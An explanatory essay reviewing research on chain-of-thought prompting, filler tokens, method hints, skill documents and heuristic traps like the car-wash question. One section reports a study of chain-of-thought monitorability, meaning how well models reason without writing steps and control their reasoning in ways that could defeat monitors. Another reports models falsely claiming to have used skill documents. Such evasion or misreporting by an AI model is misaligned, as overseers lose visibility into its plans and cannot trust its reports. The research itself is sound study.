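where the sum runs over all possible towns, and the museum tells you nothing about the river beyond which town it is in. Training gives the model good estimates of both factors on the right, but no examples of the quantity on the left. A model that writes the town and then the river is drawing from the two factors in turn.

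Prystawski and colleagues tested this with artificial data. They created networks of variables that influence one another and trained transformers on samples that each showed only a small neighbourhood of the network. They then asked about pairs of variables that had never appeared in the same sample. Generating the variables in between improved the estimates, but only when the training samples had been local, with variables that directly influence each other appearing together. A model that had seen all the variables together gained nothing from the intermediate steps.

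The explanation works best for questions that combine facts, and less obviously for long calculations. Writing steps also doesn't guarantee that a model will choose useful ones. If it writes the wrong town, it will probably name the wrong river. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) cites evidence that models have trouble exploring several lines of reasoning and drift towards answers they were already biased towards.

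### Invalid reasoning and random labels

Boshi Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, replaced the reasoning in demonstrations with invalid reasoning. An invalid version of the tennis-ball example might multiply the wrong pair of numbers and then add the result to something irrelevant, while still appearing to work through the question. Prompts with invalid reasoning achieved 80% to 90% of the performance of prompts with valid reasoning. Performance fell further when the reasoning was unrelated to the question or its steps were in the wrong order.

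The invalid steps were in the demonstrations, and the model's own working on the new question was still mostly coherent, so the result need not mean that models only imitate the look of reasoning. The demonstrations may have prompted the model to write out steps, which it could already do. Results from Kojima and colleagues support this reading. With text-davinci-002, which Wang and colleagues also used, "Let's think step by step" on its own achieved 84% of the GSM8K score reached with valid demonstrations. Invalid demonstrations therefore did about as well as a prompt that contained no reasoning to copy, and the remaining 10% to 20% may be what valid examples taught. Testing whether the content of the model's *own* steps matters requires a different experiment, in which researchers alter the chain of thought after the model has started writing it.

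Replacing the correct answers in solved examples with random ones had an even smaller effect. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 12 models, including GPT-3, using classification and multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy typically fell by no more than 5 points. Most of the benefit of the examples came from showing the model which answers were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format the response.

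Again, the demonstrations may mainly have helped the model recognise a task it could already do. If so, the result should not carry over to a task that is new to the model, where the labels are the only source of information. Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model uses labels. With two possible answers, about half of the random labels are still right, and the rest follow no consistent rule the model could adopt instead.

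*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger test, flipping the labels in the examples so that, for instance, positive film reviews carried the label "negative" and negative ones "positive". Small models largely ignored the flipped labels. The largest models followed them, and their accuracy by the original labels fell well below chance. The insensitivity to labels that Min and colleagues found was therefore at least partly due to the limits of their models and their test. Wrong labels in examples can lower a large model's accuracy.

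### Instructions that make no sense

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, varied the instruction instead of the examples. Their main task was natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Sensible prompts contained an instruction to do this. Misleading prompts contained an instruction for a different task, such as judging whether the first sentence expressed a positive sentiment. Irrelevant prompts had an unrelated remark between the two sentences, for instance about boiling bonito flakes for too long. T5, T0 and GPT-3 scored about the same with all three kinds of prompt, and better than with no instruction. Webson and Pavlick concluded that the models might not be using instructions as people do.

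That conclusion relied on a guess about people, which Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by running the experiment on human participants. They collected 597 responses, then excluded 93 people who had finished too quickly. Each person saw only one test question before the control questions, so they could not learn the task from earlier ones. For the misleading prompts, the researchers chose sentence pairs for which the two tasks had opposite answers. For example, one passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second sentence calls a female rabbit a buck. The two share many words, but the second does not follow from the first, so the answer shows which question the person or model was answering.

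The table gives results for two of the 22 prompts. Each percentage is the share of answers that were correct for the inference task, so a low score on the misleading prompt means people or models followed the instruction.

| Prompt | Humans | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading (asks whether the two sentences have the same meaning) | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
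| Irrelevant (a complaint about inflections in Middle English) | 79% | 83% | 83% | 67% | 75% |

People did what the misleading instructions asked, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the inference task anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people across the misleading prompts, but its behavior varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and the prompt in the table is an exception. Each model's score on that prompt comes from only five sentence pairs, so small differences mean little.

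With irrelevant prompts, people and models behaved alike. Given two sentences, a pointless remark and a choice of "yes" or "no", most people guessed that they should judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. Doing well with an irrelevant prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't understand instructions. Doing the wrong task after a clear instruction is better evidence, and GPT-4 did this less than the older models. Webson and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training, better data and training on human feedback may have contributed, but OpenAI had disclosed too little for them to tell. They also warn that judging whether one sentence follows from another may be an unusually natural default when someone sees two sentences, so the human results may not hold for other tasks.

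### Dots instead of reasoning

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the written steps with meaningless dots. They trained small transformers, with 34 million parameters, on two artificial problems. One was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Some models had to answer immediately, while others first received a row of dots. The models with dots solved problems that the others could not, and the gap widened as the lists grew longer.

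The dots contained no information, but they gave the model more places to compute. Each layer processes every token in the text, so the model could use different dots to check different combinations of three numbers in parallel, then collect the results at the end. A dot is the same whatever the model has just worked out, so it cannot carry a result back to the bottom layer, and the model's effective depth stays the same. Even with dots, a transformer remains within TC0. Dots can help a model search many combinations at once, but they would not let it follow an arbitrarily long series of swaps on the bookshelf, which requires writing down the order of the books.

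The models learned to use the dots only when their training combined examples containing just dots and answers with examples whose written working split the problem into independent parts. This made it doubtful that ordinary language models, whose training text contains nothing similar, were using meaningless tokens for hidden computation.

Some later models do benefit without such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, made models answer competition maths problems immediately, without written reasoning. Adding a meaningless string of counting numbers before the answer raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. The gain is modest, but it means that extra text can help a model even if it contains no reasoning. A reader could not tell from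 such text what the extra computation was for.

### How much can models do without writing?

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied what makes models better at solving problems without a chain of thought. Developers read the chain of thought to catch harmful plans, which only works if the model has to put those plans into words. The study examined models' ability to solve problems without written steps and to control what their chain of thought contains, since either could undermine this monitoring. It covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

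Models solved more without writing when their base model had a lower perplexity. A base model is the model before the later training that turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model, and perplexity measures how well it predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because better prediction usually makes a model more capable. It may therefore also reduce the model's need to write down its reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) found the same strong correlation in evidence from several sources and asked all the leading developers to publish their figures.

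Pachocki and colleagues found that some changes to the architecture also improve reasoning without written steps. The theorems suggest that any change that lets a model do more sequential work per token should have this effect, and draganover gives the example of looping, the design that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can instead make a model better at controlling the content of its chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, although they describe reasoning without written steps and controlling the chain of thought as imperfect proxies. As a reason for caution, Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

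It is also becoming difficult to measure how much a model can do without writing out steps. A common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete this way with a 50% success rate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* had too few long problems to find where the model starts to fail. Its estimate therefore includes hypothetical sets of problems, most of them far longer than the real ones (2 to 96 hours in the main version), and assumes the model would score zero on all of them.

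Developers can choose how much a model relies on written reasoning. Earlier OpenAI research, which Inc. Russia also describes, found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor, but the long chain takes more computation, which a company answering millions of requests must pay for on each one.

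## When does a hint about the method or topic help?

A request for step-by-step reasoning lets the model choose the method, which led to GPT-4o's error on the vehicle-sorting task. A method hint specifies the method instead. Such hints raise accuracy by a few points in most experiments, and by much more when they supply a formula or rule the model lacks. But a hint can have no effect even when it is correct, relevant and taken from a successful solution.

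### Hints in 2024

In *Hint-before-Solving Prompting*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2024) had models write their own hints. Each demonstration in the prompt contained a hint between the question and the solution, so the model wrote one before solving the new question. A useful hint could be as simple as a reminder that f''(x) means the second derivative.

The researchers tested self-written hints on three sizes of Llama 2 and on Mixtral, using six sets of maths and commonsense questions. The hints raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 3.7 points, depending on the model, when added to ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations, but lowered it by 0.2 to 2.8 points when added to prompts that already asked for a plan.

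Hints from GPT-4 raised accuracy by a further 9.0 points on average over the models' own hints, and took the smallest Llama 2 from 22.6% to 39.0% on GSM8K. Some of that gain may come from work GPT-4 did on the problem and included in the hint.

Agrawal, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Give me a hint*, compared good hints with bad ones. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 100 problems from each of the seven topics in MATH, along with the final answers, and had it write a hint for each problem. For a question about a coefficient in the expansion of (x − 1)^9, the hint was to use the binomial theorem. Other prompts contained either a hint with deliberate errors or a hint for a different problem.

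| Models | No hint | Helpful hint | Hint with errors | Hint for another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 53.6% | 56.2% | 46.7% | 46.3% |
| Base models | 53.9% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 28.7% |
| Closed models (GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini Flash model) | 66.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 69.3% |

Across all the models, bad hints lowered scores by more than twice as much as good hints raised them. Base models did worse even with good hints, probably because they are poor at following instructions. The two closed models handled bad hints best, losing about a point when hints contained errors and scoring 2.4 points higher with a hint for the wrong problem than with no hint. That gain is half of what they got from the right hint, so either it is noise or some of the benefit doesn't depend on the hint's content.

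### Labels that select examples

Labels can affect a model's answer even when they contain no advice. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used them to choose the solved examples in the prompt.

The researchers first asked GPT-4 to name the skill behind each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. It produced about 5,000 names, many too specific to reuse, such as "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation". GPT-4 then merged these into 117 broader skills, and the triangle and circle example became "understanding of triangles". For each test problem, the model picked one skill from the list, and the researchers gave it randomly chosen solved examples labeled with that skill.

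On MATH, GPT-4 scored 53.9% with examples that matched the skill and 50.3% with examples that matched only the broad topic, such as algebra or geometry. It also scored 50.3% with an existing method that chooses complex examples without trying to match the topic.

The fine labels worked better as an index, but this is little evidence of how either kind would work as a line in the prompt. In this experiment, the model got several solved triangle problems as well as the name "understanding of triangles."

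### Executability

If a hint names a valid method for the problem, why would it not help? Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that researchers have confused two properties of a strategy. *Usage* is how often the strategy appears in correct solutions. *Executability* is how likely a particular model is to solve a particular problem when it receives that strategy as a hint:

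U(s | x; m, π) = P(success = 1 | x, s, m, π)

Here x is the problem, s is the strategy in the hint, m is the model, and π is the prompting protocol (the prompt template, the temperature and the amount of text allowed). If a model solves the coin problem on 6 of every 10 tries when told to use stars and bars, the executability of that hint is 0.6. The number could be different for another model, problem or prompt template, so the claim that stars and bars is a good hint is incomplete unless it specifies these.

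The formula measures how often the model succeeds with the hint, so it doesn't show whether the hint helped. If the model solves the coin problem 9 times in 10 without help, the hint does considerable harm despite its executability of 0.6. This doesn't affect the choice among hints for the same problem, since they all share the same unaided score, but it distorts comparisons across problems, because almost any hint scores well on an easy problem.

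Nobody can observe the probability directly, so Liang and colleagues estimated it from three attempts per problem and hint:

estimate = (1 + number of correct attempts) / (2 + 3)

Adding 1 to the number of successes and 2 to the number of attempts stops a few lucky or unlucky attempts from producing an estimated success rate of exactly 1 or 0. Three successes in three attempts give 0.8, and three failures give 0.2. Three attempts are very few, but when the researchers retested a subset with 20 attempts, only 7.1% of the judgements about whether a hint worked changed.

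To train one component, the researchers count a hint as a failure if its estimate is 0.1 or lower. With three attempts, this formula cannot produce an estimate below 0.2, so no hint could count as a failure under the method as described.

### Why a common strategy can fail as a hint

Suppose a right-angled triangle has legs of 3 and 4, and we want the distance h from the right angle to the longest side. One solution uses similar triangles. The perpendicular from the right angle to the longest side cuts off a smaller triangle with the same shape as the whole, so h/3 = 4/5 and h = 12/5. Another solution uses coordinates. With the right angle at the origin, the longest side lies on the line 4x + 3y = 12, and the formula for the distance from a point to a line gives h = 12/√(4² + 3²) = 12/5.

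The hint "Look for similar triangles" is excellent for a solver who can see which triangles to compare. But it doesn't identify them, and finding them in a complicated figure may take most of the effort. The hint "Set up coordinates" leads to more algebra, but the model can start at once and every step is routine.

Counting the strategies used in correct solutions hides this difference, because the count leaves out everyone who looked for similar triangles and found none.

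To study the two properties separately, Liang and colleagues collected 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. They had a language model extract the main strategies from each solution, usually three to five, and sorted these into 30 types. Human solutions more often used extra lines and points, symmetry, relations between angles, and invariants (quantities that stay fixed while others change). Model solutions relied more on algebra, coordinates and equations. The difference was greatest in geometry and much smaller in algebra and number theory, where people also work mainly with symbols.

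The researchers then gave each strategy, by itself, to two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. How often a strategy appeared in solutions was a poor guide to how well it worked as a hint. Splitting a problem into cases and setting up coordinates were often better hints when they came from model solutions, particularly in geometry. Similar triangles and prime factorisation were better when they came from human solutions, although model solutions used them less. (Two hints of the same type can differ in wording and detail, which is how the source can matter.)

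Liang and colleagues suggest that the best source of a hint depends on what makes the problem hard. A human strategy is more likely to help when the right way of looking at a problem makes the solution short, while a model's strategy is safer when the problem needs many explicit steps. Consistent with this, human hints mainly reduced the larger Qwen3-14B's failures to find a problem's structure, and model hints mainly reduced its algebra mistakes. Human hints helped most in geometry and combinatorics, where model hints helped less and sometimes did harm.

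### What selected hints gained on AIME 2025

The researchers used these results to build a system that chooses hints for new problems. It collects strategies that raised success on similar problems, then adds strategies from suitable categories and some that only resemble the problem in meaning. It predicts how executable each strategy is and gives the model up to five of the best. The model then makes one attempt.

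AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year across its two papers. The scores average five runs, which makes 150 attempts. For Qwen3-14B they were:

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correct attempts out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 70.66% | 106 |
| One worked example | 70.33% | 105.5 |
| Strategies from human solutions | 72.67% | 109 |
| Strategies from model solutions | 72.00% | 108 |
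| Selected strategies from both | 74.67% | 112 |

(Half an attempt is impossible, so the worked-example score must come from a different number of attempts, or contain an error.)

Human strategies produced three more correct attempts than no hint, a gain of 2 points, and one more than model strategies. The selected hints gained six attempts, but a single problem going from never solved to always solved would account for five of those. With 30 problems, none of these differences means much on its own.

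The consistency of the results is better evidence. All three small models did better with selected hints than without help on AIME, on a held-out part of the 4,895 problems, and on a very hard set called Apex. On Apex, Qwen3-14B went from 11.02% to 14.69%. On AIME, Qwen3-8B rose from 67.33% to 74.00%, a difference of ten attempts, and GPT-4.1 and o3-mini gained roughly 4 to 13 points.

Hints chosen for their relevance did much worse on AIME than hints chosen for their executability:

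| How the hints were chosen | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 67.33% | 70.66% |
| Keyword match with the problem | 67.33% | 69.00% |
| Similar meaning | 68.00% | 70.33% |
| Similar meaning, with some variety | 68.67% | 71.00% |
| Predicted executability | 74.00% | 74.67% |

Keyword-matched hints did not change Qwen3-8B's score. The system also lost its whole advantage when the researchers removed the strategies that had worked on similar problems. Qwen3-8B fell back to 67.33%, and Qwen3-14B fell to 68.67%, below its unaided score. The benefit evidently came from the record of what had helped the model before.

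Extra computation can produce a similar improvement. Qwen3-14B scored 74.33% on AIME when the researchers took the most common of eight answers, and 75.00% with Tree-of-Thoughts, which explores and scores several partial solutions. Selected hints took far less computation per question. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B wrote about 14,100 tokens with them, compared with 35,700 for Tree-of-Thoughts and 16,300 with no help. However, setting up the hint system takes 6.4 hours of GPU time and requires problems with known answers.

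A strategy hint can also come close to giving the answer away. In one of the paper's examples, f(n) is the number of ways to write n as an ordered sum of powers of 2, and the task is to find the first n above 2013 for which f(n) is odd. One of the selected hints is that f(n) is often odd when n = 2^k − 1. The answer is 2047, or 2^11 − 1. Unless researchers check for hints like this, a test of method hints may measure how well a model copies.

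It is less clear what the work means for stronger models. Liang and colleagues rescale how often each strategy appears and how well it works as a hint, then average the differences between the two. This average gap shrinks from 0.238 for the smallest model to 0.173 for GPT-5.1, and they take the remaining gap as a sign that the problem persists. But a model that could carry out every strategy equally well would still show a gap, because solutions use some strategies more than others. Finding out whether hints fail on GPT-5.1 would require comparing its accuracy with and without them.

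### Can a small model write its own hint?

In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested whether a model that is shown the right answer can write a hint that helps it solve the question. They used eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and five sets of maths, logic and sports questions. After a wrong answer, the model saw its own reasoning, its answer and the correct answer, and wrote a hint of one to three sentences. A filter rejected hints that revealed the answer. The model then tried the question again with its hint.

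Accuracy rose by just 4.4 points on average, and this overstates how much the hints helped. The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so the hints had no chance to turn right answers into wrong ones. The models would also have corrected some of their wrong answers on a second attempt without a hint.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the hint with a bare statement that the previous answer was incorrect. Scores rose by 2.45 points on average, though they did not test every combination of model and question set. Because the sports questions have only two possible answers, a model told it was wrong can switch to the correct one. One of the smallest models gained 11 points on the sports questions with this statement, but only 1 point on GSM8K. The hints themselves contributed little, though the exact amount is unclear.

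Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Many of the long ones were repetitive, strayed from the problem or continued the problem's text. Harder problems might produce both long hints and failures, so the researchers read 100 cases of similar difficulty. In those cases too, the long hints were mostly noise, while short, specific ones led to correct answers.

The same model wrote and read each hint, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hints were bad or the model used good hints badly. In older results with GPT-4, Fu and colleagues changed the model that wrote the hints but not the model that read them. Accuracy rose by 9 points, so small models can evidently use better hints than they can write.

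### Skill documents

Developers now often package method hints as *skills*, which are named, reusable documents that tell a model when a procedure applies and how to carry it out. A skill for a theorem might state the theorem, its conditions and the usual mistakes. This is much more than a one-line hint, and can amount to a full procedure.

Su, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, measured how much these documents help. They wrote 636 skills for six existing benchmarks and mixed them with about 25,600 unrelated ones from the web. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on four of the benchmarks with no document, with the correct one, and with the best keyword match from the whole collection.

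| Questions | No document | Correct document | Best keyword match | How often the match was a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a theorem | 57.4% | 71.6% | 68.1% | 57.2% |
| Medical calculations | 53.9% | 83.5% | 59.5% | 29.3% |
| Logic patterns | 75.9% | 86.6% | 70.5% | 12.0% |
| Competition maths concepts | 65.5% | 70.9% | 70.4% | 20.6% |

The biggest gain was in medical calculations, which depend on particular formulas and scoring rules that a model may not remember. For logic patterns, keyword matching usually retrieved the wrong document, which lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. Competition maths is an exception, but that set has only 223 questions, and even the correct documents made no statistically significant difference.

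Putting more documents into the prompt to make sure the right one is included can lower accuracy. When Su and colleagues added the full text of up to eight plausible but wrong documents to the correct one, accuracy fell for every model they tested this way. Accuracy held up better when they showed only names and short descriptions and let the model choose which documents to open.

That approach relies on the model to detect when it needs help. GPT-5.4 could recognise a relevant document, as it opened a document on 36.6% of questions when a correct one was among the 50 on offer and on 3.6% when none was. It was much worse at recognising when it needed one. With a correct document on offer, it opened something on 40.2% of the questions it got wrong without help and on 34.4% of those it got right without help. Across all eight models in this test, both rates were 36.9%.

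### Applied or merely cited?

A model may report using a document that it didn't need. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 300 logic problems and six of those models on 283 maths problems as well, giving them each problem with and without a skill document. After each answer, they asked the model which skills it had used.

The logic problems use invented words, as in "every numpus is a lorpus", so a model can't answer from memory. Each problem includes a rule that leads toward the opposite answer if it is applied backwards, for example by concluding that every lorpus is a numpus. The correct document, "Forward Chaining", says to apply rules in one direction only.

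The researchers tried the correct document, the same procedure under the name "Contradiction Checking", the contradiction-checking procedure under the name "Forward Chaining", and a document unrelated to the task.

| Model | No document | Correct document | Right procedure, wrong name | Wrong procedure, right name | Answers changed by correct document | Answers changed by irrelevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
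| GPT-5.4-nano | 39% | 88% | 82% | 46% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% | 81% | 79% | 28% | 56% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 74% | 73% | 58% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini initially scored below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because of the traps, and the document more than doubled their scores. Almost all of the benefit came from the procedure rather than its name. Contradiction checking is also a valid method for logic problems, but it barely helped these models. Liang and colleagues found the same distinction between relevance and executability in competition maths.

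GPT-5-mini already solved every problem, so a correct document couldn't raise its score, but a corrupted version that allowed rules to be applied backwards cut it to 81%. Most of the other models did about as well with the corrupted version as with the correct one.

When given the correct document, the models claimed to have used it in 97% to 100% of logic problems, while it changed 1% to 56% of their answers. On the maths problems, they claimed to have used it in 87% to 100% of cases, and it changed 7% to 20% of their answers. Hu and colleagues call a claim of use "performative" when the model would have given the same answer without the document.

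That label is too harsh for many of these cases, because a model can follow a procedure faithfully and still reach the answer it would have given anyway. A changed answer also does not prove that the model used the document. An irrelevant document changed 31% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, slightly more than the correct one did, so many of its changed answers may have been accidental. The evidence that GPT-5.4-nano used the document is much stronger. The correct document changed more than five times as many of its answers as the irrelevant one did, and nearly all of those changes were improvements.

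The claims are still useless as a record of what affected the answer, because the models make them almost every time. Reading the reasoning doesn't solve this. When a language model read it and judged that the document had affected the answer, it was right 31% of the time, which is no better than the 34% of all runs in which the document had changed the answer. In a separate test, teams of models worked on the logic problems without any skill documents and still named a skill or its supplier in 59% to 100% of cases.

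### Topic labels on their own

None of these seven studies measures the effect of adding only a topic label, such as "This is a combinatorics problem", to a prompt, so direct evidence on such labels is thin. Didolkar and colleagues used labels to fetch solved examples, and Hu and colleagues changed the name above a procedure while leaving a procedure in place.

There is some reason to expect a topic label to have only a small effect. GPT-4 could label problems by specific skill on its own, so a label as broad as "combinatorics" would rarely have given it new information. A label might help more with a weak model, or with a problem whose subject is hard to recognize. It could also do harm if it is wrong, or if it points to the obvious method when the problem needs another one. Sometimes the model knows the subject and the method but has overlooked a constraint that no topic label would mention.

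A proper test would compare the plain prompt with versions that add a correct label, a wrong label or a neutral sentence of the same length. The neutral sentence is essential because irrelevant text changed up to 44% of a model's answers in the logic experiment. If 14% of answers flip, as in the earlier invented example, the test would need about 2,700 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain.

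## Why do known concepts fail to reach the answer?

A skill document helps most when it contains something the model doesn't know. But models, like people, also fail questions when they already have all the knowledge they need. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that only the tumour receives a full dose.

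The students had memorised three stories for a recall task before they saw the problem. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined and only small groups can pass safely. The general divides the army and sends a group down each road, so that they all arrive together. The researchers told 12 of the students that one of the stories might give them a hint, without saying which one or how. Eleven of the 12 (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 students the researchers didn't tell, only three (20%) found it, and two of those three gave a partial solution and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Without any story, fewer than 10% of people solve the problem.

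Both groups had recalled the general's story equally well, so memory doesn't explain the difference. Twelve of the 15 said they had never thought of using the stories.

The gap is not always this wide. In another of the 1980 experiments, 35% to 43% of participants succeeded without a hint, according to *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026). Pedone (2001) reports that, across Gick and Holyoak's work, about 10% succeeded with no story and 30% with one, and roughly another 50% succeeded after the hint. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

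Noticing that an idea is relevant isn't always enough either. Kilov describes a study in which students learned to solve a problem about arranging plants in a garden, then tried a similar one about arranging a band. Even when the researchers told them which numbers corresponded, only 50% to 68% succeeded. The rest knew what to use but could not apply it. Language models also fail in both ways, sometimes missing the relevant idea and sometimes noticing it but failing to apply it.

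### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly across repeated trials.

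The models surely encode the fact that a car wash needs a car. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the question in 20 separate runs, and it never recommended driving. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 runs. The follow-up question is a strong nudge, but it adds no new facts.

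To see what drives the wrong answer, Li and colleagues measured how strongly open-weight models lean towards walking. (Anyone can download these models and read off their token probabilities.) They placed the marker "Final:" straight after the question and calculated a decision score:

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a positive score favours walking, the wrong answer. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, six models averaged between +2.2 and +13.8, which corresponds to odds of about 9 to 1 and a million to 1 in favour of walking. They did little better on similar questions about filling a car's tank and replacing a flat tyre. Across all three scenarios, they preferred the right answer on 9 of 108 prompts.

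The researchers then replaced one phrase at a time and recorded how much the score changed. In "I need my car cleaned. The car wash is 100m from here", the first sentence gives the goal and the second gives the distance. For Qwen3-8B, contradicting the distance changed the score by 30.3 and contradicting the goal changed it by 0.8, a ratio of 38. The lowest ratio among the six models was 8.7.

These ratios exaggerate how little the goal matters. Dividing by a number as small as 0.8 makes them unstable. Contradicting "100m" also presumably means naming a long distance, which is a good reason to drive whatever the errand. When the researchers used neutral wording, the ratios fell to between 1.2 and 19, and the revised paper no longer relies on their size.

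Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test that varied only the distance. They placed the car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, then did the same with a coffee shop, where walking is fine if it's close. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, in all seven models (the original six and GPT-OSS-120B), the car-wash scores fell with distance much as the coffee-shop scores did, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The car-wash scores were lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1.

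So the errand did affect the models' answers, but only as one factor weighed against the short distance. The original six switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving at every distance, but for much the same reason that the others failed. Its score favoured walking only weakly even for coffee 10 metres away (+0.9), and needing the car washed lowered that score by about 2.5, which was enough to change the recommendation to driving.

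All of these scores describe the model's immediate answer, before it has written any reasoning. A chain of thought might correct that answer.

### Five hundred everyday traps

Li and colleagues' Heuristic Override Benchmark extends the test to other situations and lets models answer freely. Each of its main questions sets a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, against an unstated requirement. One question is whether the quickest way to get a 500-pound safe upstairs is to carry it alone or hire movers. The benchmark has 500 prompts, including reworded versions and controls, and the researchers sampled ten answers to each from 14 models.

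The models answered an average of 84.2% of the 142 main questions correctly. The hardest questions were those like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. Accuracy on these was 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored about 60% on them.

*BrainBench* found a similar weakness in eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its 100 questions cover 20 kinds of trap, and those with an implicit physical constraint tied for the hardest, at 40% on average. In one, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the choice is to walk or sail. GPT-4o got none of this kind right. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, and extended thinking added only about 3 points for the two models tested both ways. With five questions per kind, the finer comparisons are rough. (The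 paper describes ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, which would be three runs.)

Accuracy was higher when the tempting cue was weaker, as the weighing account predicts. Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios, each in three versions with cues of different strength. In one scenario, the car wash was 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Accuracy was 70.0% with the strongest cue, 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest. The first version of the paper found no consistent trend under a stricter score, which counted a question as correct only if all ten answers were right.

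### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model that always recommends driving would pass the car-wash test without accounting for where the car is. To catch this, Li and colleagues rewrote the questions so that the hidden requirement no longer applied. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card from a car wash five minutes away can walk.

In the first version of the paper, 12 of the 14 models did worse on the rewritten questions. Average strict accuracy, which requires all ten answers to be right, fell from 69.2% to 50.9%. Many of the earlier correct answers appeared to have come from a general preference for the more cautious or laborious option.

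According to the revised paper, this comparison was too loose to prove the point. The original and rewritten questions differed in length by about ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs were close enough to count as minimal pairs. The grading was also unreliable. The language model that judged the answers was shown the hidden requirement, and Li and colleagues found that such a judge can mark nearly every correct answer as wrong when the requirement doesn't apply.

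They therefore built a new test, CORE-100, with 100 pairs of questions that differ by a few words at most. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Human raters had to agree on the right choice in both versions, and the models chose between two labelled options, so no judge was needed. The main measure is selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

p_A is how often the model picks the cautious option when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it picks the same option when the requirement is absent. A model that always drives has a perfect p_A of 1 but a selectivity of 0, because it also drives when the requirement is absent.

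| | Cautious option, requirement applies | Cautious option, requirement absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models tested were more likely to apply an absent requirement than to miss a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the cautious option in both versions. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because their ratings were also used to select the questions.

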